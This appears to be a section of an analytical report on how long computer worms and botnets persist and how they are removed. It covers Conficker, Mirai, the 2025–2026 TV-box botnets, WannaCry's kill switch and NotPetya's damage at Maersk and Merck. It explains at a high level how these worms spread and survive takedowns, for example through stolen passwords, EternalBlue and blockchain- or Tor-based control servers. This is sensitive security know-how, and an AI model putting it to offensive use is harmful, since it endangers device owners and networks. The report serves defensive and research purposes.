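Conficker kept coming back even in companies, which have staff whose job is to remove worms. Microsoft (2012) attributed 92% of Conficker infections in organisations to weak or stolen passwords and 8% to the unpatched hole. For all computers, including those in homes, Batchelder and colleagues attribute 60% of cases to passwords and 20% to the hole. Another 15% were infections older than the antivirus software that found them, and 6% were attempts to spread through USB drives or similar devices.

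The contrast is clearest for Windows XP. On company computers, 88% of the attacks used passwords and 12% used the hole. On home computers, 46% used passwords and 51% used the hole. Company computers are usually connected to many others through shared folders and accounts, so one password can give access to many of them.

The tables for companies and homes count attacks that Microsoft's security software blocked, so the 92% figure may not hold for the unprotected computers that Conficker infected. Repeated attempts may also have inflated the share for passwords, because when Conficker got in with a password, it created a scheduled task that tried to infect the computer again at regular intervals.

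According to Dark Reading (2012), when an administrator logged in to an infected computer to repair it, Conficker could use the administrator's access to infect other computers on the network. Installing the patch did not prevent this. It would have been safer to find the infected computers and protect the administrator accounts before starting repairs.

Conficker could also return to shared folders after it had been removed. Antivirus software on a server would clean a folder, and then an infected office computer would connect and put the worm back. Batchelder and colleagues write that the original source was often a computer in the backup system, where many organisations had relaxed security to improve performance. They suggest setting up a decoy folder that anyone on the network can write to, and recording which computers try to put the worm there.

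The Honeynet Project, a network of security researchers, heard from organisations that had cleaned their computers and found Conficker on them again immediately after a restart. The project responded with a "vaccination" tool that kept the first three versions of the worm from infecting a computer.

### The cost of leaving a neutralised worm in place

An internet provider could reasonably ask why it should spend money on removing a worm that nobody controlled. To answer this, Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker logs with those of GameoverZeus, a newer botnet that was a serious threat at the time. Over six weeks in late 2014, the GameoverZeus sinkhole recorded about 1.9 million addresses and the Conficker sinkhole 12 million. About 284,000 addresses appeared in both, which was 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses.

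That figure may be too high, because providers reassign addresses over six weeks and several computers can share one address. Comparing the lists day by day reduces the first problem and gives an overlap of 6%. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* gives a figure of up to 10%. Even 6% is high, given that each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers. An earlier study of 85 lists of malicious addresses found that independent lists typically overlapped by less than 1%.

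Conficker turned off updates and antivirus software, which may have let GameoverZeus in. But neglected computers could also have caught both independently, so the overlap does not show that one infection led to the other. In either case, a provider that ignored its Conficker list was ignoring customers who were unusually likely to have a more dangerous infection too.

Defenders also have to keep working to keep a worm neutralised. At 250 names a day, the Working Group had to hold more than 90,000 names a year for as long as infected computers remained. Other worms have come back into use after defenders disrupted them. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) describes a worm that is distributing new malware seven years after police seized its servers.

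### How many infections are left

Counts of Conficker became rarer and harder to compare after 2014. DomainTools, an internet data company, reported that sinkholes were still routinely recording over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared (about 2015). This fits well with the earlier decline of 37% a year, which would have reduced a million infected computers in September 2014 to about 630,000 a year later.

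The security company Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. This is much higher than the sinkhole estimates, but those describe the number of computers infected at one time, while Trend Micro's figure is a total for the year and may count the same computer several times. It is therefore weak evidence that the worm had recovered. In the first quarter of 2019, HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency centre, recorded 565 addresses with Conficker, which still made it the third-largest botnet in the territory, after Mirai and WannaCry.

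There seems to be no published worldwide estimate for 2025 or 2026. If the decline continued after 2014 at the median rate, about 3,000 infected computers would be left in December 2026, or about 40,000 at the rate of the slowest countries. The higher figure may be the better guide, because the slower countries make up more of the total as the others finish cleaning up. Both figures assume that the rate stayed constant for another twelve years, which nobody has measured.

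## Mirai and later botnets of household devices

Mirai is a worm that infects cameras, video recorders, routers and other household devices. It appeared in 2016, and its operators used it to flood websites with traffic. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack in October 2016 on the internet company Dyn, which disrupted Netflix and Twitter. Between January 2016 and April 2018, Çetin and colleagues recorded Mirai traffic from 96 million addresses, about 88% of which belonged to home broadband providers. The number of devices was much smaller, because a device's address can change.

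Conficker infections declined with a half-life of about a year and a half. Mirai infections usually disappeared within days, often without anyone trying to remove them. Yet Mirai was still one of the most common types of device malware four years after it appeared.

### Why household devices are hard to clean

An infected camera usually keeps working, so its owner has no reason to suspect an infection. The internet provider can see that something in the household is infected, but usually not which device. Antivirus software doesn't run on cameras, and the steps for securing a camera differ from model to model, so a provider can give only general advice.

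Many devices also can't be fixed. Cao and colleagues took apart a video recorder whose administrator account had no password. The owner couldn't set one because the recorder's built-in storage was read-only, and nobody could update its software either. One manufacturer, Hangzhou Xiongmai, planned to recall 4.3 million cameras from the US market, but the researchers thought many would stay in use because people had little reason to return a camera that worked.

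As with Code Red, restarting a device removes Mirai but leaves the device as vulnerable to infection as before. Mirai also disables the timer that would restart the device if it froze.

### A trial of quarantine

Çetin and colleagues worked with a European internet provider that placed infected customers in a walled garden, where they could reach only 41 approved domains, including webmail, online banking and antivirus tools. If they tried to go anywhere else, they saw a notice about the infection and how to remove it. They could leave by filling in a form about what they had done, but the provider could not check their answers. After two quarantines within 30 days, they had to ask staff to release them.

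Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The provider quarantined 40, sent another 40 the same advice by email, and told the other 43 nothing for 14 days. The researchers also followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017 with an older notice, and infected customers of its business service and its cheaper consumer brand, who received no warnings. In all groups, a customer counted as not cleaned if the infection showed up again in the 21 days after the 14-day test.

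| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined (trial) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed (trial) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not warned (trial) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantined earlier, older notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper brand, not warned | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business service, not warned | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine helped remove infections. After two weeks, about 3 of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected, compared with 11 of the 43 who received no notification. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but its size is uncertain because the groups were small.

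Email had no detectable effect in the trial. In later interviews, only 8 of the 16 customers interviewed from the email group remembered receiving the message, while all 18 from the quarantine group remembered theirs.

Many quarantined customers misunderstood the problem but solved it anyway. About a third told the provider that they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which doesn't clean an infected camera. After about five days, 60% of these customers were clean, a level the others reached in little more than one day, but both groups reached 90% within two weeks. Around 40% of quarantined customers said they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got an email. Unplugging a camera works even if the owner doesn't know what Mirai is, but the owner loses the use of the camera.

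Of the 137 customers in the two quarantined groups, 22 complained that they couldn't work, and six threatened to cancel their contracts. The researchers think the cost of running a walled garden and the fear of losing customers explain why few providers have one.

The provider could quarantine only the customers on its list of infections, which on a typical day included about a tenth of the infected customers the researchers could see. Cleaning 92% of that tenth would remove only about 9% of the visible infections. The list covered more households over time, with 658 of the provider's addresses appearing on it in ten and a half months. By the end of the trial, the number of infected home customers visible each day had fallen from about 150 to under 80. There was no comparable count for a similar network without quarantine, so it is unclear how much of the fall quarantine caused.

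### Cleanup without a warning

Even among customers who were not notified, 74% no longer had an infected device after two weeks. Infections also disappeared at four other providers in the same country, so this was not peculiar to one company.

Restarts probably explain much of the disappearance of infections in the unwarned group. About 37% of that group's infections showed up only once or twice and vanished within an hour. People switch household devices off, unplug them or move them, and any of these removes Mirai.

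This explanation fits the business customers, whose infections lasted three times as long as those of the unwarned home customers. The businesses had more routers, security cameras and video-conferencing equipment, which companies tend to leave on. Across the study, about half of the infected cameras and recorders were still infected after 14 days, compared with about 20% of routers and storage units, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers could not identify most of the devices.

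### The missing reinfections

Restarts explain why Mirai disappeared from devices, but not why it didn't return. In the laboratory tests, six of the seven devices were typically reinfected within an hour. The seventh, a camera that refused all logins for 30 minutes after a failed attempt, stayed uninfected for the full 48 hours of the test.

A household that only restarted its video recorder should therefore have been infected again within the hour. But when the researchers followed the 97 customers from the earlier quarantine for another five months, they found only five (5%) infected again.

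Customers' own fixes may not fully explain why the quarantined customers stayed clean, because most of the unwarned customers also stayed clean for at least 21 days and had no reason to fix anything. Many of the quarantined customers said they had taken steps such as changing the password, leaving the device unplugged, or resetting a router so that the device was no longer reachable from the internet.

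The researchers ruled out some other explanations:

- Infected customers could have seemed to disappear because their internet addresses changed, but the provider's records showed which customer had each address.
- Another security warning could have prompted the unwarned customers to act, but the provider sent them none during the 14 days.
- The devices could have been unusual, but those the researchers identified were similar to Mirai's victims worldwide.

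Other malware might also have taken over the devices. The researchers recognised Mirai by a quirk in the packets it sent to unused addresses, and a rival program's packets might not have that quirk. They thought a takeover was unlikely, because Mirai was still active and the missing customers did not reappear in two other sources of infection data, but they could not rule it out.

Some devices may have been infected on another network. For example, someone might take a storage unit to a friend's house, where Mirai infects it, and then bring it home to a better-protected network. A device might also be reachable from the internet only some of the time, if a router opens a connection to it and later closes it. The study has no data on how often either happens. The researchers were confident that the low reinfection rate was real but found no satisfactory explanation for it.

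### Later studies of Mirai cleanup

A second trial, in May and June 2019, also supports quarantine but makes natural cleanup look less effective. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) covers 177 infected customers of a Dutch provider and its subsidiary. The researchers had planned three equal groups, but a mail server fault stopped emails from reaching 43 customers, so they moved those customers to the unwarned group. That left 59 customers quarantined, 16 emailed and 102 not warned.

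The researchers reached 95 of the customers by phone and reported cleanup rates for them. After two weeks, 90% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 73% of the emailed customers and 51% of those not warned. The email figure covers only 11 people, so it is not very informative.

Far fewer of the unwarned customers got rid of their infections than the 74% in the first trial. One possible reason is that Rodríguez and colleagues counted any suspicious scanning from a household as an infection, even without Mirai's quirk. If rival malware had taken over devices in the first trial, some of those households could have been wrongly counted as clean. The devices were also different. In 2019, about a third of the people surveyed blamed a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that many of them used for home automation. A new version of Mirai was exploiting a hole in the automation software.

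The researchers estimated that competing malware in a household reduced the probability of cleanup by 54%. Some of this relationship may follow from the definitions, because they identified competing malware from the same kind of scanning that made a household count as infected.

Customers could clean their devices without following all the advice in the notice. It listed five steps: identify the device, change its password, restart it, reset the router and change the router's password. Of the customers who received the notice, 92% took at least one step, but only 24% took all five. Completing all five increased the probability of cleanup by 32%, but receiving the notice had a stronger effect than the number of steps completed. Most customers who received no notice but whose devices became clean reported taking none of the steps.

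A smaller study, *A Visit to the Crime Scene* (Bouwmeester, 2020), found far more reinfection. It followed 17 customers of the Dutch provider KPN by phone or video as they tried to clean their devices. Sixteen could identify the infected device, but only six completed every step. Most of the others failed to change the device's password, or restarted the router instead of resetting it to factory settings. Three cleanups failed, and five reinfections occurred during the seven-week experiment. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but these results are closer to what the laboratory tests would predict. It is risky to assume that the first study's 5% applies everywhere.

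Providers can also try to stop Mirai from reaching devices, but there is weaker evidence that this works. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) compared 342 broadband providers in 83 countries using data from 2016 to 2020. Infection counts varied up to a thousandfold between providers with similar numbers of customers. More than three quarters of the providers had reduced the number of customer connections that exposed services Mirai used to get in, but this had no significant effect on infections. One likely reason is that newer versions used other ways in. Çetin and colleagues found that by 2018 Mirai was mainly targeting the web pages people use to manage their devices, rather than the remote login service that the original had attacked.

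General cleanup work looked more promising. Providers in the top quarter for reducing other device malware had 48% fewer Mirai infections, relative to their size, than those in the bottom quarter. The difference was 29% when providers were ranked by how much they reduced malware on ordinary computers. The researchers could not separate the providers' efforts from their customers', and well-run providers may have had other advantages.

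### Rival versions of Mirai

Mirai's source code became public in 2016, and other people used it to build dozens of variants, which compete for the same devices. According to Cao and colleagues, once Mirai controls a device, it shuts down other malware there and closes several routes that rivals could use to get in. A restart removes Mirai and reopens those routes, so the next variant to reach the device can take it over. The owner may remove one infection only to get another, and shutting down one botnet can leave more devices for its competitors.

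Some researchers wanted defenders to join this competition with a "white" Mirai that would spread by itself and close the openings in each device. Cao and colleagues objected that it would overload small devices, would often reach them after the real Mirai, and would be illegal without the consent of the owner or manufacturer. They proposed that the owner restart the device at an agreed time, so that the manufacturer could immediately install a protective program over the internet. Their prototype kept Mirai out. But like Mirai, the protection disappears at every restart, so the manufacturer would have to keep reinstalling it for as long as people used the device.

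Mirai may depend on its operators more than its reputation as a worm suggests. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen analysed 300 million infection attempts against 7,500 decoy devices and found that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators did not keep adding newly infected devices.

In the terms of the SIS model, the removal rate γ is higher than the growth rate β, so the infection should shrink to nothing. It persists because operators infect a further number of devices, a, each day. While most vulnerable devices are still uninfected, the equation becomes

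dI/dt = (β − γ)I + a

and the number of infected devices settles at

I = a/(γ − β)

Suppose β is 0.2 per day, γ is 0.3 per day and the operators add 1,000 devices a day. The botnet settles at 10,000 devices. If the operators stop adding devices, it halves about every seven days, even without extra cleanup. For a botnet like this, arresting the operators could do more than warning the owners, provided nobody else takes over the devices.

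### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent device botnets have relied heavily on Android TV boxes, which stream films and television. Some of these boxes are a security risk even when new. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) describes the Superbox, which costs about $400 and was for sale at Best Buy and Walmart. It offers unlimited access to streaming services without monthly fees, but security experts warn that it requires software that relays strangers' internet traffic through the owner's network. Someone who has paid $400 for this access is unlikely to throw the box away because of a warning.

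Aisuru and Kimwolf are closely related botnets run by the same operators, according to *Kimwolf v7*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Aisuru began infecting devices such as routers and cameras in August 2024, and the operators moved on to Android TV boxes with Kimwolf about a year later. Kimwolf could reach devices behind a home router through services that relay traffic from inside the home, so a router that blocks incoming connections is no longer enough protection.

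By December 2025, Kimwolf had infected about 1.8 million devices, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. Unknown parties took down its control domains at least three times that month (Unit 42 counts two disruptions), but the botnet came back each time. Hive Security (2026), a small security blog, reports that Kimwolf once lost 600,000 devices and was back to 2 million within days. Those figures need better evidence, but a fast recovery is plausible if the devices stayed vulnerable and the operators could infect them again.

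A larger operation followed on 19 March 2026, when authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports more than three million infected devices. Some of the botnets' attacks had reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly fifty times Mirai's record attack in September 2016.

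The authorities contained the botnets by seizing domains and servers, but left owners to clean their own devices. There seems to be no public count of how many devices remained infected.

Kimwolf's developers had already prepared for such a seizure. Unit 42 found a new version on 3 February, six weeks before the operation. Earlier versions located their control servers through ordinary domain names, which a court can order a registrar to hand over. The new one looks up the address in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, which is copied across thousands of computers around the world. If that fails, it uses a backup address on Tor, a network that hides where servers are. No registry controls these addresses, so defenders can't ask one for help as they could with Conficker. Unit 42 believes that the developers added the Tor backup in response to the December takedowns, which would mean they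 did so within about two months.

In May, police arrested a Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf. The botnet was still active in August, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, although it is unclear whether the same people were behind the new version.

The new version of Kimwolf also no longer contains code for finding and infecting other devices. Separate programs do that, so this version is not strictly a worm. Like the Mirai variants in Griffioen's study, it depends on a constant supply of new infections from outside. Defenders would have to cut off that supply as well as shut down the control servers.

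Other TV boxes are infected before anyone buys them. BADBOX 2.0, a botnet that became widely known in 2025, included many such devices. Another botnet, XCPE, had more than 1.3 million TV boxes when Google and its partners shut it down in late October 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that the manufacturer, Videostrong, deliberately built the boxes with a hidden way to control them and sold access to criminals. Google also took down the domains that controlled those criminals' own malware, and expected this to cut off at least 10 million more devices. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that these included karaoke machines and Android-based healthcare devices.

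Unlike Mirai, XCPE would survive ordinary use of the device. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) explains that if an owner uninstalls the malicious program, the box reinstalls it from its own storage at the next restart. Restarting a box, which probably accounted for much of the removal in the Mirai trials, therefore restores the infection. Google has banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices, but the ban doesn't remove the program from boxes already in people's homes. Without new system software, it could stay on them until their owners replace them. That could matter for AI agents too, if small models become able to run on such boxes.

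## WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

WannaCry and NotPetya were Windows worms that appeared less than seven weeks apart in 2017 and used the same stolen tool, EternalBlue. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue to break into Windows computers through a hole in their file-sharing system. Microsoft released a patch for the hole in March, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Anyone could then use it against computers that still lacked the patch.

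A researcher stopped WannaCry on its first day by registering a web address, but that didn't remove it from infected computers, and antivirus software was still blocking WannaCry in 2026. NotPetya wrecked the computers it infected, so their owners had to rebuild them. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt tens of thousands in about five weeks.

### WannaCry's stop switch

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer, demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them, and looked for other computers to infect, both on the local network and at random internet addresses. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) puts the number of infected computers at more than 200,000, in at least 100 countries.

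Before doing any of this, each copy tried to connect to a long, meaningless web address, and shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address at first, so every copy went ahead. Then Marcus Hutchins, who tracked botnets for the security company Kryptos Logic, found the address in the worm's code and registered it, as he routinely did with such addresses. He didn't yet know that this would stop the worm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, puts the registration about seven hours into the attack.

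WannaCry's creators probably added the check to keep the worm from being studied, rather than as an off switch, according to Mackenzie in *WannaCry Aftershock*. Researchers often run malware on isolated computers that fake a reply from any web address, so a reply from an address that doesn't exist would suggest that the worm was running on one of these computers.

According to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), each copy checked the kill switch's address only once, when it started. After the registration, a copy that reached a new computer ran, got its reply and quit before it could encrypt anything or install itself permanently. But the computer still had the same security hole, so WannaCry could attack it again a minute later.

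Computers infected before the registration stayed infected, and their files stayed encrypted. WannaCry started with Windows, so at every restart it checked the address again and quit. Copies already running didn't check again, but WannaCry scanned for new computers to infect for only 24 hours, so most of these copies would have stopped spreading within a day of the registration.

In the SIS model, the stop switch cut the growth rate β to nearly zero but did not change the removal rate γ. It contained the worm with unusually little effort, because Kryptos Logic had to control only one domain name, compared with 250 new names a day for the Conficker Working Group.

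The growth rate did not fall to zero. Two weeks after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic believed that most of the contacts with its address came from fresh attacks on unpatched computers rather than from old infections restarting. Some copies of the original worm must therefore still have been spreading, most likely because they couldn't reach the address when they started. A firewall could cause this, and some network operators may also have blocked the address because they knew it was connected with WannaCry. Such blocking is a sensible precaution against most worms, but in this case it put the operators' own computers at risk.

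The address also has to stay online indefinitely. If it went offline, any original copy that started up would encrypt files and spread again. Attackers tried to take it down within days, some by using Mirai botnets to flood it with traffic. Kryptos Logic kept it running and later moved it to Cloudflare, which specialises in absorbing such attacks.

### Copies without the check

Other people soon released altered versions of WannaCry. Some checked a different address, which defenders could register in the same way. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports registering one such address on 15 May and receiving about one connection per second. Kryptos Logic found that these versions hardly spread.

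A version with no working check had appeared the day before. Suiche found in *WannaCry new variants detected* (2017) that it could still spread but couldn't encrypt anything, because its encryption program was damaged and wouldn't unpack. Suiche assumed this was a temporary mistake that the attackers would fix. Apparently nobody did, and the broken version became the most successful one.

Mackenzie, of the security company Sophos, examined 5.1 million WannaCry attacks that its software had blocked in the last three months of 2018. The original file appeared only 40 times, which researchers' own tests could explain. The rest of the attacks came from more than 12,000 altered files. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of these, which accounted for nearly 98% of the attacks. In all of them, someone had disabled the check, and the encryption program was damaged. The most common file, used in 29% of the attacks,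 was the one that had appeared on 14 May 2017.

Unlike the original, the broken version didn't check for the stop switch, so the switch couldn't stop it. It also didn't encrypt anything, so owners had no reason to look for it. It gave computers some protection from the original, because WannaCry skips computers that already have a copy, but they were still open to anything else that used the same security hole. Mackenzie's team checked some of the attacked computers by hand and found that nobody had updated them for at least two years.

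Patching alone would not have ended the spread either. The patch keeps WannaCry out, but a computer that was already infected when it was patched keeps attacking others.

### How much of WannaCry is left

Kryptos Logic's address worked as a sinkhole and provided a count of infections, but the count was poor because news reports had published the address and curious people opened it in their browsers. *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017), by MalwareTech (Hutchins's pseudonym), excluded those visits and reported 416,989 connections by the morning of 19 May. After about two weeks, Kryptos Logic had recorded about 727,000 internet addresses that probably belonged to victims.

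Kryptos Logic thought the real number of computers was much higher, at two to three million. Many addresses each sent hundreds or even tens of thousands of requests a day, far more than one computer could produce by restarting. Large networks behind one address would explain this, but so would a few computers that WannaCry attacked repeatedly, since every attack produced a request. The estimate is therefore much less certain than the count of addresses.

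Eighteen months later, the numbers had barely changed. Jeffrey reports in *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* that the stop switch received more than 17 million contacts in one week from over 630,000 IP addresses. China, Indonesia and Vietnam accounted for nearly half the traffic, the United States for about 1% and the United Kingdom for less than 0.2%. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* gives a count of 220,648 addresses for a single day. The weekly count is higher partly because computers' IP addresses change and partly because some computers didn't contact the stop switch every day.

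Jeffrey describes these as infected computers on which WannaCry lies dormant. Kryptos Logic's earlier analysis suggests that many were instead unpatched computers that the worm kept attacking but failed to install itself on. Those computers usually have no copy of WannaCry to remove, so only the patch would help.

Contacts may have declined slowly after that. Jamie Hankins of Kryptos Logic said that the switch had prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019. The late 2018 rate works out to about 73 million a month, so this would be a fall of nearly a fifth in roughly six months, or a half-life of a little under two years. Two figures are weak evidence of a trend, especially since they count contacts rather than computers, but the result is close to Conficker's median half-life of a year and a half.

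Attacks by the altered versions, which never contact the original address, seemed to be increasing. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* reports more than 4.3 million blocked attacks in August 2019, compared with 5.1 million in the last three months of 2018. Some of the increase may reflect a change in the number of Sophos customers.

WannaCry was still active in 2026. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* lists it as the most common named ransomware family, behind only a catch-all category. Kaspersky's software protected 71,860 users from ransomware that quarter, about 5,100 of them (7.14%) from WannaCry. These figures cover only blocked attacks on one company's customers, so they don't show how many infected computers remain or how many of the copies could still encrypt files.

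### The outbreak at TSMC

WannaCry could still do serious damage after the stop switch. On the evening of 3 August 2018, it broke out in the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips. Staff had connected new manufacturing equipment to the network without first checking its software for infection. TSMC admitted in its annual report that its firewalls had failed to stop the spread.

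The infected equipment ran Windows 7 without the patch, which was by then 17 months old, according to ZDNet's *TSMC says variant of WannaCry virus brought down its plants*. The worm made computers keep restarting, so the machines they controlled could not work. TSMC reported no damage to its data, which suggests this variant couldn't encrypt files. Even so, the outbreak cost the company about $85 million.

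On the afternoon of 5 August, TSMC (2018) reported that about 80% of the affected equipment was working again and that it expected to restore the rest the next day. Recovering 80% in about 42 hours corresponds to a half-life of roughly 18 hours. TSMC then introduced an automatic system to keep unprotected equipment off its network. Over the same period, WannaCry's worldwide numbers were falling very slowly or not at all.

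### Why NotPetya left nothing to clean

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017. Russian military hackers had taken over the update servers of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program used by most companies that paid tax in the country, and released the worm through those servers. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's military.

NotPetya used EternalBlue to get into unpatched computers. It then used a second tool, Mimikatz, to collect passwords that Windows had left in memory, and logged in with them to computers that did have the patch (Columbia SIPA, 2022). As with Conficker, an administrator's password could give it access to a whole network, but NotPetya spread much faster. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) reports that it took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

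NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not get victims a key. It scrambled the part of the disk that a computer needs to start, and nobody could reverse this. Because a wrecked computer can't infect others, NotPetya could not persist for years on neglected machines as WannaCry did. Victims didn't have to remove the worm, only replace what it had destroyed.

### The rebuild at Maersk

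Maersk carries about a fifth of the world's shipping containers. NotPetya got into its network through one computer in Odessa, where an executive had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's head of security the following year, said that most of the damage was done within seven minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. Staff ran through the offices unplugging computers, but as with Slammer, containment came too late to save much, because disconnecting the whole network took more than two hours.

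Maersk had backups of nearly all its individual servers, three to seven days old, but it seemed to have lost its directory of accounts, which records who may use which systems. About 150 servers around the world each held a copy of the directory and constantly updated one another. This protected Maersk even if many of the servers failed, but NotPetya reached them all at once. Without the directory, staff couldn't bring the other systems back into use.

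One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline before the attack. WIRED places the server in Ghana, where the internet connection was too slow to send several hundred gigabytes. An employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London. Powell, who had not yet joined Maersk at the time, places the server in Lagos and says the copy went to Copenhagen. The handover in Nigeria may explain why the accounts differ on the server's location.

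Maersk recovered its directory by luck. Powell said that NotPetya was designed to destroy online backups and concluded that companies need offline copies. Restoring the directory still took nine days, and Powell thought a company should aim for 24 hours.

The attackers had been able to enter networks through M.E.Doc for months before they released the worm. A backup from a few days before the attack would have been free of NotPetya but could still have contained something else the attackers had left behind, so Maersk needed to check what it restored.

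Maersk ran its recovery from an office in Maidenhead, near London. To prevent reinfection, it confiscated every computer there from before the attack and put up signs threatening to discipline anyone who used one. Staff bought new laptops from local shops instead. Deloitte, a consultancy Maersk hired, worked out how NotPetya spread and checked every newly built server before it went into service.

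In Copenhagen, staff reinstalled Windows from USB drives in a cafeteria, with 20 PCs at a time lined up on the dining tables. They treated every computer as infected, so they didn't have to check each one. They wiped every disk, and employees lost whatever they had stored only on their own computers, including contacts and family photos.

While Maersk reinstalled its IT systems after NotPetya, it kept its ships moving with paper, spreadsheets, personal email accounts and WhatsApp. One customer booked 500 containers by WhatsApp. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that cargo volume had fallen by only 20%, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. But one freight agent told WIRED that some of the containers he had sent on the day of the attack were lost in ports for three months.

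### Ten days or five weeks

Snabe said in January 2018 that Maersk had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. Other accounts give longer times because they count different things.

| Time taken | What Maersk had restored | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | The directory of accounts | Dark Reading |
| 10 days | 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs, 2,500 applications | Snabe, in iTnews |
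| About 2 weeks | Enough of the network to start giving PCs back to most staff | WIRED |
| 5 weeks | Core systems, over 60,000 laptops, an upgrade to Windows 10 | Deloitte |
| Nearly 2 months | The rest of the software | WIRED |

The ten days Snabe cited almost certainly weren't enough for all 45,000 PCs, since most employees only began to get theirs back after about two weeks. His figure of 4,000 servers is doubtful too, because Deloitte describes checking all the new servers but counts just over 1,200 in ten days. Most likely, Maersk took ten days to get its most important servers and applications working, and Snabe gave the totals for the whole project.

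Deloitte's five weeks is the better figure for removing a worm from every computer in a company. It includes the laptops, as well as improvements that weren't strictly needed for Maersk's recovery, such as the new version of Windows. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* describes the same five weeks as a rebuild of the "entire technology estate", which is a slight overstatement if some staff were still rebuilding software three weeks later. Both Snabe and Deloitte had an interest in making the recovery sound impressive, but the longest timeline, from WIRED's mostly anonymous sources, still comes to only about two months.

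This speed was expensive. WIRED reports that Maersk in effect let Deloitte spend without limit, and that up to 600 people from the two companies worked in Maidenhead at once. Snabe put the total cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million, including lost business. Most of the employees WIRED interviewed thought the true figure was higher.

### Slower recoveries at Merck and TNT

NotPetya affected the American drug company Merck for much longer. The attack temporarily shut down Merck's production. Partly because of the shutdown and partly because of higher demand, Merck had to borrow doses of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, from a US government stockpile. Merck reported that the borrowing reduced its sales by about $240 million in the third quarter of 2017, and it was still replacing borrowed doses in 2018.

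In its results for 2018, Merck estimated that the attack had cost it $260 million in sales in 2017 and another $150 million in 2018. Nearly half of the 2017 losses came in the last three months of the year, at least three months after the attack. These figures measure lost sales, so they don't show that Merck was still rebuilding computers in 2018. A drug factory can take months to make up for lost production even if all its computers are working. But the figures do show that the damage may continue well after the last computer is clean.

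FedEx's delivery subsidiary TNT Express needed months to recover some of its data, according to WIRED. It warned in 2017 that part of the damage would probably be permanent. Even a company that replaces its computers quickly can't recover data it has no copy of.

### What the two worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They consider $1 billion to $4 billion plausible for WannaCry and $3 billion to $10 billion for NotPetya.

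The NotPetya figure is the better supported of the two. It is based mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight large companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among the businesses that depended on them. The total may be too high, because customers who couldn't buy from one company may have bought from another. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all companies in Ukraine, where about three quarters of the infections occurred. Adjusting for the missing infections raises the total to about $17 billion, which is above the top of the published range.

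Halstead and Righetti also estimated the worldwide cost from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack had cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. This gave only $2.6 billion. In the same article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

The estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion starts from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million, then scales that up to the whole health service and from there to the world. The report that gives this estimate expresses little confidence in it. The upper figure assumes that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which is unlikely because NotPetya did more damage to each computer. But a rougher calculation in the same report, which assumes that the worldwide cost was proportional to the cost to the health service, gives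 $4.4 billion to $68 billion. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the $1 billion to $4 billion range suggests.

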